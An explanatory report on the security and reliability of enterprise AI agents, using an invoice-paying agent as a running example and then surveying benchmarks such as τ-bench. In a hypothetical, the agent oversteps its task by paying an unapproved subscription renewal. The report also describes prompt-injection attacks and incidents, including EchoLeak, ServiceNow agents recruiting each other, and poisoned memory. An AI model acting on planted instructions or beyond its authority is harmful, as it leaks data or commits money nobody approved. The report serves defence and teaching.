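# Security and reliability of AI agents in enterprise software, and what formal models contribute

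## What is an agentic enterprise application?

An agentic enterprise application is business software in which an AI agent acts on company systems such as email, customer records, code or payments. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and repeats this until a task is done. For example, an agent that handles an invoice can pay it, whereas a chatbot that answers a question about the invoice leaves a person to decide what to do with the answer.

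An agentic enterprise application can do the same work as conventional business software, such as paying invoices, but it chooses its steps differently. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes conventional applications as software whose logic is mostly written in advance by programmers, which largely limits what it can do. An agent chooses its next step while it runs. This lets it handle situations that nobody listed at design time, but it also means that nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

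### From language model to agent

A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that takes text as input and produces a continuation one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers train it further so that, when it is given an instruction, its output is usually an attempt to carry the instruction out. Generating the output normally involves some random sampling, so the same input can lead to different outputs. Because a language model produces only text, it cannot open a mailbox or move money on its own.

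Tool calls give it that reach. A tool call is a request by the model, carried out by surrounding software, to run a named function with given arguments. Engineers supply the model with a list of functions and a description of each, and the model writes its request in an agreed format. For an agent that pays suppliers, one request might look like this:

```
pay_invoice(supplier="Harlow Paper", amount=1840.00, purchase_order="PO-4471")
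```

At this point the company's bank account has not changed. Ordinary software still has to read the line and either run the function or reject the request, so a security check fits naturally between the request and its execution.

The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, data, tools and execution environment. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, points out that the harness does not by itself isolate the agent from the machine it runs on. The execution environment and the controls around it must provide that isolation.

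The harness also runs the loop that turns a model into an agent. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, describe an agent as a program in the form of a loop, where on each pass a model decides what to do next. In plain words:

1. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text the model gets at this step: instructions, retrieved documents, results of earlier tool calls.
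2. The model produces either a tool call or a final answer.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the function and adds the result to the context.
4. The harness goes back to the first step, unless the model has finished, a limit on time or money has run out, or the surrounding platform has stopped the run.

Nobody knows in advance how many passes a task will take, what it will cost or which route it will follow, because these depend on what the model outputs at each pass.

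A company whose suppliers email their invoices might use an invoice agent with five tools: read the accounts mailbox, look up a purchase order, look up a supplier's record, pay an invoice, and send an email. Its instructions are to pay invoices that match an open purchase order and pass everything else to the accounts staff. On the first pass, the model requests the newest email, an invoice from Harlow Paper for $1,840 that quotes order PO-4471. On the second, it requests that order, which is for 40 boxes at $46 each, or $1,840 in total. On the third, it requests the supplier's record and finds that the bank account there matches the one on the invoice, so on the fourth it issues the payment request shown above. The harness returns a confirmation, and the model writes a one-line summary and stops. If the supplier had written that six boxes were out of stock and the invoice would need correcting,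 the run would have gone differently, even though no programmer had written a branch for missing boxes.

The model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's email as text in the same context. Anyone who can email the company can therefore add text to that context. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker gets an agent to follow their instructions by placing text in material the agent reads.

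The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to put whatever should influence the next step back into the context, which has a fixed maximum size. Steinder and Franke therefore distinguish this short-term memory from long-term stores, which are databases that the harness searches when something in them seems relevant. The invoice agent might save a note that Harlow Paper bills delivery separately and retrieve it a month later, even if the note is wrong.

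Companies seldom build every tool themselves. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Under MCP, a small program called a server sits in front of a mailbox or an accounting system and publishes the functions an agent may call there, with descriptions in ordinary language. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) observes that these descriptions enter the agent's context and so amount to outside instructions that change how it behaves. The protocol standardises how agents and tools communicate, but Steinder and Franke object that it does not specify how to guarantee that the resulting behaviour is safe or reliable. An update may also add a function that writes data to a connector that could previously only read it. OpenAI advises companies to keep such new functions switched off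 until the responsible person has reviewed them.

Finally, the agent needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys or temporary access tokens that the mail server and the payment system use to identify a caller. OpenAI recommends using tokens that expire quickly and work only for the current task, and keeping long-lived secrets out of the model's context. With a valid token, an agent can still make a call that the company did not want.

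### An invoice and a renewal

OpenAI illustrates the difference by comparing three ways of processing invoices. An employee compares the invoice with the purchase order and the supplier's record, notices unusual details, and decides whether to go ahead or ask someone. Conventional software applies fixed validation and payment rules very quickly and always in the same way, and stops when an input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which of its tools to use, and adapts when information is missing. For a routine approved invoice, all three result in the same payment to the supplier.

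Now suppose the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and invoice processing depends on it. The employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and asks someone with the authority to approve it. Conventional software stops because no rule covers the case. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription would keep the invoices moving, which is its task, and try to pay for it.

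This case is hypothetical, and OpenAI gives no figure for how often agents behave this way, but it shows what a list of permissions can easily miss. The payment system would find that the token is valid, that the signing service is an approved supplier because the company paid it last year, and that the amount is under the limit. The payment would pass every check even though nobody at the company has decided to buy another year of the service.

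For the paper invoice, somebody made the decision to buy some weeks earlier, and the purchase order records it. The payment settles a debt the company already owes. The renewal has no purchase order, so paying would commit the company to a contract and its legal consequences. Permission to use the payment system allows the payment but does not replace the missing decision to buy.

OpenAI's answer is to limit the agent's authority to the task it was given and to require independent approval for any new commitment, while routine invoices go through as before. For the invoice agent, a rule in the payment system that every payment must match an open purchase order would do much of this work, provided that the agent cannot create purchase orders. (Conventional software with careless rules could pay for a renewal as well, if an invoice for one arrived. It would not go looking for a subscription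 to renew.)

### The security vocabulary

Computer security traditionally has three goals, and the invoice agent can fail at each of them. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. The agent breaches confidentiality if it emails Harlow Paper's prices to a rival paper merchant. Integrity means that data and actions stay correct and that only authorised changes occur. The agent violates integrity if it overwrites a supplier's bank account number with a wrong one, whether a fraudster or a misread scan caused the error. Availability means that the system works when people need it. The agent fails at this if it requests the same purchase order repeatedly until its budget runs out, leaving the day's invoices unpaid.

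Security engineers also work from some older design principles, which Christodorescu and colleagues examine one by one for agents.

Least privilege is the principle that a program gets only the access its task needs. The invoice agent should read the accounts mailbox and no other, and it should be able to look up purchase orders but not write them. The principle is fairly easy to apply to a phone app, because the app has a fixed purpose and its developer can declare the permissions before anyone installs it. A general-purpose agent's task isn't known until someone types a request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent told to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a service where programmers manage code. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs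 different permissions. The invoice agent is an easier case because its task is much the same every morning.

Complete mediation requires that every access is checked, with no path around the check. Suppose engineers build a limit into the `pay_invoice` function, and someone later gives the agent a web browser that is logged in to the company's bank. The limit still works, but the agent can now bypass it by paying through the browser. Payment rules are also hard to apply to clicks and keystrokes, which are how an agent operates a browser, so the engineers have to find a later point where a click has become a recognisable payment order.

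The trusted computing base consists of the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. The smaller and more predictable it is, the better. If only a sentence in its instructions prevents the invoice agent from paying an unknown bank account, the language model is part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues regard this as the central difficulty with agents, because a component that refuses improper requests 99% of the time still leaves an attacker the other 1% to exploit. If the payment system itself rejects any account that is not in the supplier file, the model is no longer part of the trusted computing base for that rule. The payment system and the supplier file still are, and so is whatever controls who may edit the file. An agent with permission to update supplier records could add an unknown account to the file and then pay it.

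### How much damage is possible

A consequential action is a tool call whose effect matters outside the agent, such as paying, sending, deleting or publishing. Some of these effects are easier to repair than others. An honest supplier will refund a double payment, but money sent to a fraudster may be unrecoverable, and a price list disclosed to a competitor can't be made secret again. Steinder and Franke point out that no existing operating system distinguishes between operations that a user can reverse, operations that a later action can compensate for and operations that are final, or requires higher authority for the final ones.

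OpenAI proposes three terms for assessing an agent before a company deploys it. The reachable surface covers which information and systems are open to the agent, what it can do with them and where it can send the results. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with security controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can bring about before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

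The invoice agent's reachable surface includes the mailbox, the purchase orders, the supplier file, the payment system and any email address. Suppose the payment system pays only accounts on file and requires a manager's approval for any payment above $5,000. The maximum completed effect is still more than $5,000, because the rule limits the size of each payment but not the number of payments. With 200 suppliers on file, one mistaken payment of $5,000 to each adds up to $1 million. If the system also halts after paying $20,000 in a day until a manager reviews the payments, the most the agent can pay out without that review falls to $20,000.

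Neither limit restricts access to the mailbox, so the blast radius still includes every confidential email the agent can read and forward. OpenAI makes a similar point about an agent that drafts replies to customers. Requiring a person to approve each message limits what the agent can send, but the agent has still read the sensitive record, and the contents may leave by another route that the company permits.

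These are aids to thinking, and OpenAI gives no formula for them. They are useful because they draw attention to what an agent can finish on its own, which a list of the systems it connects to does not show.

### How common such agents are

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on the consultancy McKinsey's yearly survey of AI in business. The survey defines agents much as this report does, as systems that act in the real world and can plan and execute several steps of a workflow on their own. At organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, meaning that it had gone beyond experiments and pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed flat at 22%. McKinsey collected 1,719 responses online from 97 nations between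 4 May and 8 June 2026 and weighted them by each nation's share of world GDP, but it does not claim to have drawn the respondents at random.

Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation regularly used AI of some kind, but the U.S. Census Bureau finds far less use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts AI use of any kind at about 18% of American businesses, based on a survey that sampled some 1.2 million firms and received replies from about 117,000 (roughly 10%). Part of the gap arises because most firms are small; when firms are weighted by number of employees, the share rises to 32%. The surveys also differ in their questions and in the countries they cover. Even so, McKinsey's respondents probably come from companies keener on AI than most, so its 40% is best treated as a rough figure for large firms of that sort.

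The numbers are smaller within any single business function. The highest is in IT, where 12% of Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents report scaling agents. None of these figures separates agents that can complete a payment from agents that only prepare one for a person to approve.

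## How can outsiders take over a company's agent?

An outsider can take over a company's agent by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the agent reads. The outsider does not need to steal a password or break into a server, because the agent treats the planted instructions as part of its task and acts on them with the permissions the company gave it.

The attack comes in two forms. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system, as when a customer tells a shop's support chatbot to ignore the refund rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that it later processes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate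 hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. The indirect form is usually the bigger worry for an agent inside a company, because its users are employees but the emails, tickets and web pages it reads can come from anyone.

Prompt injection harms whoever connected the model to their data. It differs from jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get a model to produce content its maker forbids. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two often ignore injection because they think of it as a way to embarrass the model's maker.

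### One stream of text

Willison, a software developer who popularised the term "prompt injection", took it from SQL injection, an attack on websites that is nearly thirty years old. A vulnerable website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. If the visitor types a command, the database runs it. Engineers solve this with parameterised queries. The program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database treats the text as a value whatever it contains.

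David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that language models can be fixed in a similar way. A database handles commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, which includes both the company's instructions and the supplier's email. Developers can train a model to prioritize the company's instructions, mark the email as data, or scan it for suspicious content. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but the underlying technology still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

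### The confused deputy

David C prefers to treat prompt injection as a case of the confused deputy, a problem security engineers have known about for decades. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he describes as the nearly true story behind the name.

Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, let its customers run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form computers can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. Tymshare also kept its billing records in that directory. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

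The customer had no authority over the billing file, and the permission check worked correctly. Hardy explains that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not indicate which one it was using for a particular write. He points out that blocking the name of the billing file leaves other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory shuts out people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

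Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without a capability for the billing file cannot select it as the output.

The invoice agent is a deputy in the same sense. A supplier cannot log in to the payment system, but the agent can. If a supplier's email gets the agent to pay for goods that nobody ordered, the attacker has used the agent's authority, and the payment system receives a valid token and the name of a known supplier.

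Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to language models. In his compiler, separate pieces of code wrote statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could give each the right authority. A model's tool call can depend on everything in its context, and no line of code separates the company's instructions from the supplier's. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can call, and to limit the damage with ordinary software. If a company cannot accept the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

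He also likes a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, the rule would limit the invoice agent to preparing a payment once it has read a supplier's email. Something else would have to approve the payment, because a supplier may ask for money but not release it.

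### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The harm a hijacked agent can do depends on its tools, and some combinations are much worse than others. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker who has all three can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent read the private data and send it out. This method of stealing data doesn't work if any of the three is missing.

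The invoice agent has all three, because it can read the company's purchase orders, receive email from suppliers and send email. The company could let the agent email only suppliers on file. That would keep data from strangers, but a supplier on file could still try to get a competitor's prices.

An outward channel can also be hard to recognise. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as one, including a tool that only loads an image or displays a link for someone to click. He lists 14 cases from April 2023 to February 2025 in which researchers found such leaks, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and others. Vendors promptly fixed almost all the leaks he has collected, usually by closing the outward channel. That protects the data but leaves the model as easy to mislead as before. When a company assembles its own agent from several connectors, no single vendor can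 close the channel for it. Willison criticises the Model Context Protocol, the connector standard, for encouraging this kind of mixing.

The trifecta only tests whether an agent can be used to steal data. An agent can be tricked into making a fraudulent payment if it reads untrusted content and has access to the payment system. For example, an invoice agent with no email tool could still pay a false invoice.

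### Why an agent cannot ignore what it reads

An agent must be able to take instructions from outside text, such as its tools' documentation. The most direct remedy would be to stop it from following any instruction it finds in a document, web page or tool result, but the agent would then not be very useful.

Christodorescu and colleagues call this ability dynamic instruction following. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise a GitLab issue, and the agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both. Text on the page has changed the task, as it does in an attack, but the user is probably pleased. They distinguish helpful changes from attacks by where the text came from and how much it changed the task. A supplier's email might say that today's invoice replaces one sent in error last week, and also that the company should skip its usual checks. The agent should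 take the first statement into account but not the second. Both come from the same sender, so in this case only the size of the change helps to tell them apart.

They compare the problem with dynamic code loading, in which a program fetches and runs additional code while it is already running. Browsers do this constantly, since almost every web page brings its own scripts. Browser makers dealt with the danger by putting a boundary around the loaded code:

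- A Content Security Policy determines which outside scripts a page may load.
- The same-origin policy limits which data a script can read.
- A sandboxed frame isolates outside content from the rest of the page.
- Subresource integrity checks that a script hasn't changed since the developer approved it.

A browser can manage the scripts on a page because it fetches each one from a known address and can confine what it does. Agents lack both safeguards. The origin of an instruction in an agent's context is hard to establish, and training a model to rank some instructions above others confines them only with some probability. A website's owner also decides which scripts belong on the page, whereas users give agents incomplete instructions and expect them to find the rest as they work. Even in ordinary software, dynamic code loading remains difficult to secure, and Android discourages developers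 from using it.

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that even a model that never obeyed instructions in text labelled as data would stop only some injections, though many, because it would still have to use the data. The invoice agent takes the amount from the invoice, so a false amount can lead it to request a wrong payment without following any instruction. They point to a similar weakness in tool descriptions, where misleading examples of how to use a tool can lead an agent to fill in the wrong arguments. Because data influences the output of any model that acts on it, some checks would still be needed outside the model even if it separated instructions from data perfectly.

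### The Microsoft 365 Copilot leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built a working attack on it and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker only had to send an employee an email, and the employee did not have to click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved that email along with internal documents, and its answer sent confidential details to the attacker's server. The attack could expose anything Copilot could read on the employee's behalf.

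Copilot had no tool for sending email, but data could leave through the window that displayed its answer, because the window automatically loaded images from the web. Microsoft had three safeguards. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions but missed ones that resembled normal business correspondence. A filter removed outside links from answers but missed some forms of link. The window could load content only from approved addresses, but these included a Microsoft service that could fetch content from other addresses.

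The link filter and the address list did not achieve complete mediation, because each covered the routes its designers had considered but left another open. Reddy and Gujral also see a failure of least privilege, because Copilot brought a stranger's email into the same context as internal documents.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images out of external content, and that customers can reportedly keep external messages out of its context in some situations. Excluding external messages addresses the problem closer to its source, but Copilot may then miss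 something relevant in an external email.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from a production system. That claim seems too broad unless it is limited to attacks that need no click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier leak from the same product, Microsoft's Copilot, which a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. In that case, the employee had to click a link in Copilot's answer. Microsoft has since published a notice, with a 2026 reference number, about another Copilot flaw, now fixed, that could disclose information. It classes that flaw as command injection, which need not involve a prompt.

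### The ServiceNow agents that recruited each other

ServiceNow sells software that organisations use to manage support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can pass work to one another. When one agent cannot finish a task alone, a background component looks for another suitable agent on the same team.

Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a security firm, found in 2025 that an attacker could exploit this feature through a ticket. He created an account that could write tickets but not read other people's, and used it to file a ticket containing instructions for an agent. When an administrator asked a harmless agent to categorise the ticket, that agent called on a second agent that could edit records. Together they copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket, where his account could read them. In other tests, the agents gave administrator rights to an account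 or sent records out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

This is very close to what happened at Tymshare. The access rules correctly blocked the low-privileged account from reading the confidential ticket directly. But the agents ran by default with the privileges of whoever started the task, in this case the administrator, regardless of who had written the text they read. Least privilege failed at the level of the team, because the categorising agent's effective permissions included those of every agent it could recruit. Someone who reviewed only that agent would have found little to worry about, since it could only read and summarise tickets. ServiceNow's defaults put agents on the same channel into one team and made them discoverable to each other, and Costello found that users often did not realise this.

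ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as designed. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that the company updated its documentation, emailed customers about the risk and credited him with the finding, but left the feature on by default. Costello also calls the behaviour "expected" under certain default options, which he finds more alarming than a bug (The Hacker News, 2025). According to AdExchanger, he objects to the default because he thinks organisations should choose to switch the feature on.

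ServiceNow has a reasonable argument that its customers pay for specialised agents that share work. But customers can accept a risk only if they know about it, and default settings mostly affect people who have never looked at them. ServiceNow quickly fixed another flaw that Costello's team found, which let an attacker who knew an account holder's email address impersonate them. That flaw was plainly a software error, whereas the agents that recruited each other had broken none of the system's rules, so customers had to fix that problem themselves.

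AppOmni advises companies to require a person's approval whenever an agent edits records or sends email, and to split agents into small teams so that an agent reading tickets cannot reach one with greater powers. Splitting the teams limits what a hijacked agent can do, but doesn't prevent the hijacking. AppOmni also recommends continuous monitoring, but it sells a product for this, so that advice deserves some caution. Its account of the behaviour is more reliable because ServiceNow confirmed it.

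### Poisoned memory

An instruction injected through an email normally loses its effect when the run ends and the harness clears the context, but long-term memory can preserve it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in the ChatGPT app for Mac, which can save notes for use in later conversations. A malicious document or website could get the app to save an instruction that made it send the user's conversations, including future ones, to the attacker's server.

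Christodorescu and colleagues classify this attack partly as a failure of tamper resistance, the principle that an attacker must not be able to alter the trusted computing base. The app treated its saved notes as trusted, but an outsider could write them. The fix added a check on which web addresses ChatGPT will contact, which makes it harder to send stolen data out but does not by itself keep false notes out of memory. Christodorescu and colleagues would also have the app propose each note to the user before saving it, as some other agents do.

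ChatGPT's Mac app is mainly for individuals, but an enterprise agent with long-term memory has the same weakness. The invoice agent may hold a true note that Harlow Paper bills delivery separately. If an outsider added a false note that Harlow's invoices need no purchase order, it might influence a payment months later. The false note cannot get an invoice paid without a purchase order if the payment system itself requires one.

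Cleaning up after an attack takes more than deleting the email that delivered it. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) writes that a dormant instruction can sit in the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), in the agent's memory, or in an add-on or configuration file. The damage may look identical in each case, but the repair is different. Deleting the email doesn't clear the agent's memory, and replacing the model doesn't remove a malicious add-on. Matsuoka also looked for public cases of the worst combination, in which a dormant instruction in many agents leads them all to destroy data on a signal, but found none up to 5 August 2026. Researchers or real incidents had demonstrated the parts separately.

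Researchers have also done little to measure defences against these slow attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests attacks building up across sessions. Companies therefore have no standard score for comparing how well products protect an agent's memory.

### Compromised connectors and packages

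An attacker can also supply a tool that the agent uses. A 2026 Cisco report, summarised in Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, describes a fake email connector published on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package silently copied outgoing messages to an attacker's address.

In this case, the malicious code in the connector could copy a legitimate email as the agent sent it. A defence against prompt injection would have had nothing to detect, because nobody had to deceive the model. The confidentiality of the mail depended on the connector, which made the connector part of the trusted computing base. Least privilege would help only a little, because an email connector has to handle outgoing email. Reviewing a package before installing it is the more relevant safeguard, and a separate check on recipients at the mail server might catch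 the extra copies.

The same article mentions a leak through a genuine connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An attacker planted hidden instructions in an issue, a public request or bug report, and an agent that read the issue leaked data from private repositories. Willison notes that this one connector supplied the whole trifecta, since it could read public issues, read private code and publish changes. Limiting the connector to the repository the programmer was working on would have kept the agent from reading other private code.

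Chu describes a third possibility, in which a malicious connector hides instructions in its tool descriptions. The agent cannot distinguish such a connector from a legitimate one.

### Eleven attacks by principle violated

Christodorescu and colleagues examine 11 attacks on agents and name the security principles each one violated. They find that all 11 violated secure information flow, which requires that data move only between places allowed to exchange it. This principle covers both leaked secrets and untrusted text that steers an agent's actions. The table lists the other principles they name.

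| Attack | What the attacker could obtain | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, the 2024 leak | Emails and other private data | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, a coding agent: exposed ports | The agent's files | Least privilege |
| Devin: leaked secrets | Passwords and keys | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT memory | The user's conversations | Tamper resistance |
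| Amp, a coding agent | Control of commands on a developer's machine | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek, a chatbot | The user's account | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools that use a model | Clipboard control and data leaks | Complete mediation |
| Operator, OpenAI's browser agent | Personal details from a logged-in site | Human weak link |
| Cursor, a code editor | Code secrets and cloud credentials | Least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance |
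| Claude Code, a coding agent | Access keys | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix, an attack on agents that operate a computer | Control of commands on the computer | Least privilege, human weak link |

Least privilege failed in six cases, complete mediation in four and tamper resistance in three. The "human weak link" principle is that people are often the easiest part of a system to deceive. The ClickFix attack, which criminals first developed to trick people, also worked on the agent.

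The classification of all 11 cases as information-flow failures is less informative than it looks, because prompt injection by definition involves untrusted text influencing an action, so nearly any successful attack of this kind will count. The other classifications involve judgement. For example, Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could contact outside servers, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one. Christodorescu and colleagues classify this as a failure of least privilege, but a path around an approval check could equally count as a failure of complete mediation. Because they chose the cases as illustrations, the totals do not measure how common each failure is.

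OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its ranked lists of software weaknesses, puts prompt injection first on its list for applications built on language models. A single attack can fall under several of the list's categories. Reddy and Gujral use the 2023 edition to classify the steps of EchoLeak under prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling, disclosure of sensitive information and overreliance.

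## How do agents fail when nobody attacks them?

An agent that reads only honest text can still get a result wrong, handle the same task differently from one run to the next, leave company systems half changed, or act outside its authorised task. The invoice agent could do any of these:

- It misreads $1,840 as $1,480 and underpays Harlow Paper. This is a wrong result.
- On Monday it passes an invoice with no order number to the accounts staff. On Tuesday it receives a similar invoice, guesses the order number and pays. This is inconsistency between runs.
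- An invoice covers two purchase orders. The agent pays the part that belongs to the first order, reaches its time limit and stops. This is a half-finished change.
- It pays to renew the document-signing service. This is an action outside its authorised task, even if the renewal was a good idea.

A half-finished change can be worse than no change. An untouched invoice stays in the queue, where somebody will find it, but a partly paid one may look as if somebody has dealt with it. Engineers can sometimes undo the completed part if they planned for that.

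Testers who only compare results will miss some actions outside the authorised task. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating enterprise agents, gives the example of a procurement agent that identifies the right supplier but acts under the wrong delegated authority. The order looks correct, and testers find the problem only if they check who was entitled to place it.

### How small errors add up

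Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and an error at one step has no bearing on the others. The chance that the whole task goes right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

So the agent fails at about two tasks in five, although it rarely gets any given step wrong. To succeed at 95% of such tasks, it could make only about one error in 1,000 steps. Short tasks fail much less often. The invoice from Harlow Paper took four tool calls, so the agent's chance of success was 0.99^4, or about 96%.

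Errors are often not independent, and how much this matters depends on what the 99% measures. If it is the success rate at each step in runs with no earlier errors, the multiplication is exact even when errors are not independent. If it is an average over all runs, the share of 50-step runs without an error can be anywhere between 50% and 99%, depending on how the errors cluster. The share is 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, 50% if no run contains more than one error, and 60% if errors are independent.

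Errors tend to cluster because the context carries an early mistake into later steps. *Advancing agent benchmarking to knowledge and voice*, from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, describes this in tests of agents that talk to customers by phone. Once a voice agent mishears a name or an email address, it cannot confirm who the caller is, and everything after that fails. Likewise, if the invoice agent confuses Harlow Paper with another supplier called Harlow, it will look up the wrong record and then compare the wrong bank account. When errors cluster like this, multiplying the average success rates of individual steps underestimates how reliable whole tasks are, but a run that goes wrong is likely to contain several errors.

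An agent can also notice an error and repair it. If it repairs half of its errors, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of completing all 50 steps rises from 60% to 78%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance rises to 95%, the same as for an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none.

Current models recover well from technical faults. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) injected faults into an agent's tools, such as failed logins and failed calls, with a probability of 20%. Most models completed nearly as many of their tasks as they did without the faults. But a failed login produces an error message, so the model can see that something needs fixing. If the invoice agent pays $1,480 instead of $1,840, the payment system returns an ordinary confirmation with no error message.

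Recovery can also cause harm. Suppose the agent requests a payment and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent cannot determine whether the money has moved, so it may pay twice if it tries again or leave the invoice unpaid if it doesn't.

### Succeeding every time

A company that processes invoices every day needs an agent that succeeds each time, which an average success rate does not measure very well. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed a measure called pass^k (read "pass hat k"). It is the chance that all of k independent attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks in a test. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, then for that task

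pass^k = p^k

An older measure, pass@k ("pass at k"), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the two move in opposite directions as k grows:

| Attempts (k) | All succeed (pass^k) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 99% |
| 4 | 66% | 99.99% |
| 8 | 43% | 99.999999% |

Pass@k suits programming problems, where a model can write eight versions of a function and automatic tests can pick out one that works. It is a poor measure for the invoice agent, because the agent cannot make eight payments and keep only the best one.

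Pass^k is averaged over tasks, so it can also differ between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, but the first has a pass^8 of 43% and the second 90%. Most companies would prefer the second agent, because they can learn which tasks it fails at and give those to a person.

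To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, count the c successes, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k runs contain no failure:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For example, if an agent succeeds in three of four runs, there are six possible pairs of runs. Three of those pairs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%. Squaring the observed success rate of 75% would give 56%, and on average this method overestimates the agent's reliability.

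### Testing agents on customer service

τ-bench itself is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks with known correct outcomes. The agent plays a customer-service worker for a shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It has tools for reading and changing a database and a written policy to follow, and a second language model plays the customer. The shop's database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will settle for whichever of the two saves more money.

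Yao and colleagues wrote the tasks so that each has only one correct outcome under the policy. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database matches that outcome exactly and that the agent told the customer any required figures, such as the refund. This catches both wrong results and half-finished changes. For example, the airline's policy does not allow changes to the cheapest tickets, so an agent may have to cancel a booking and make a new one. An agent that cancels but fails to rebook, which would leave a real customer without a flight, fails the task.

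The check is less reliable at catching authorisation failures. An agent that returns the right item without first getting the customer's confirmation breaks the shop's policy, but still passes because the final database is correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

On τ-bench, a benchmark published in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. When each shop task was attempted eight times, it succeeded all eight times on about 25% of them (a measure called pass^8). If every shop task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

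Newer models score much higher. Sierra, where Yao and colleagues developed the benchmark, reports that leading models now routinely exceed 80% on a single attempt at the shop and airline tasks and at a later set of telecom tasks. Errors in the benchmark also lowered some of the early scores. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Sierra has since corrected many of the original tasks.

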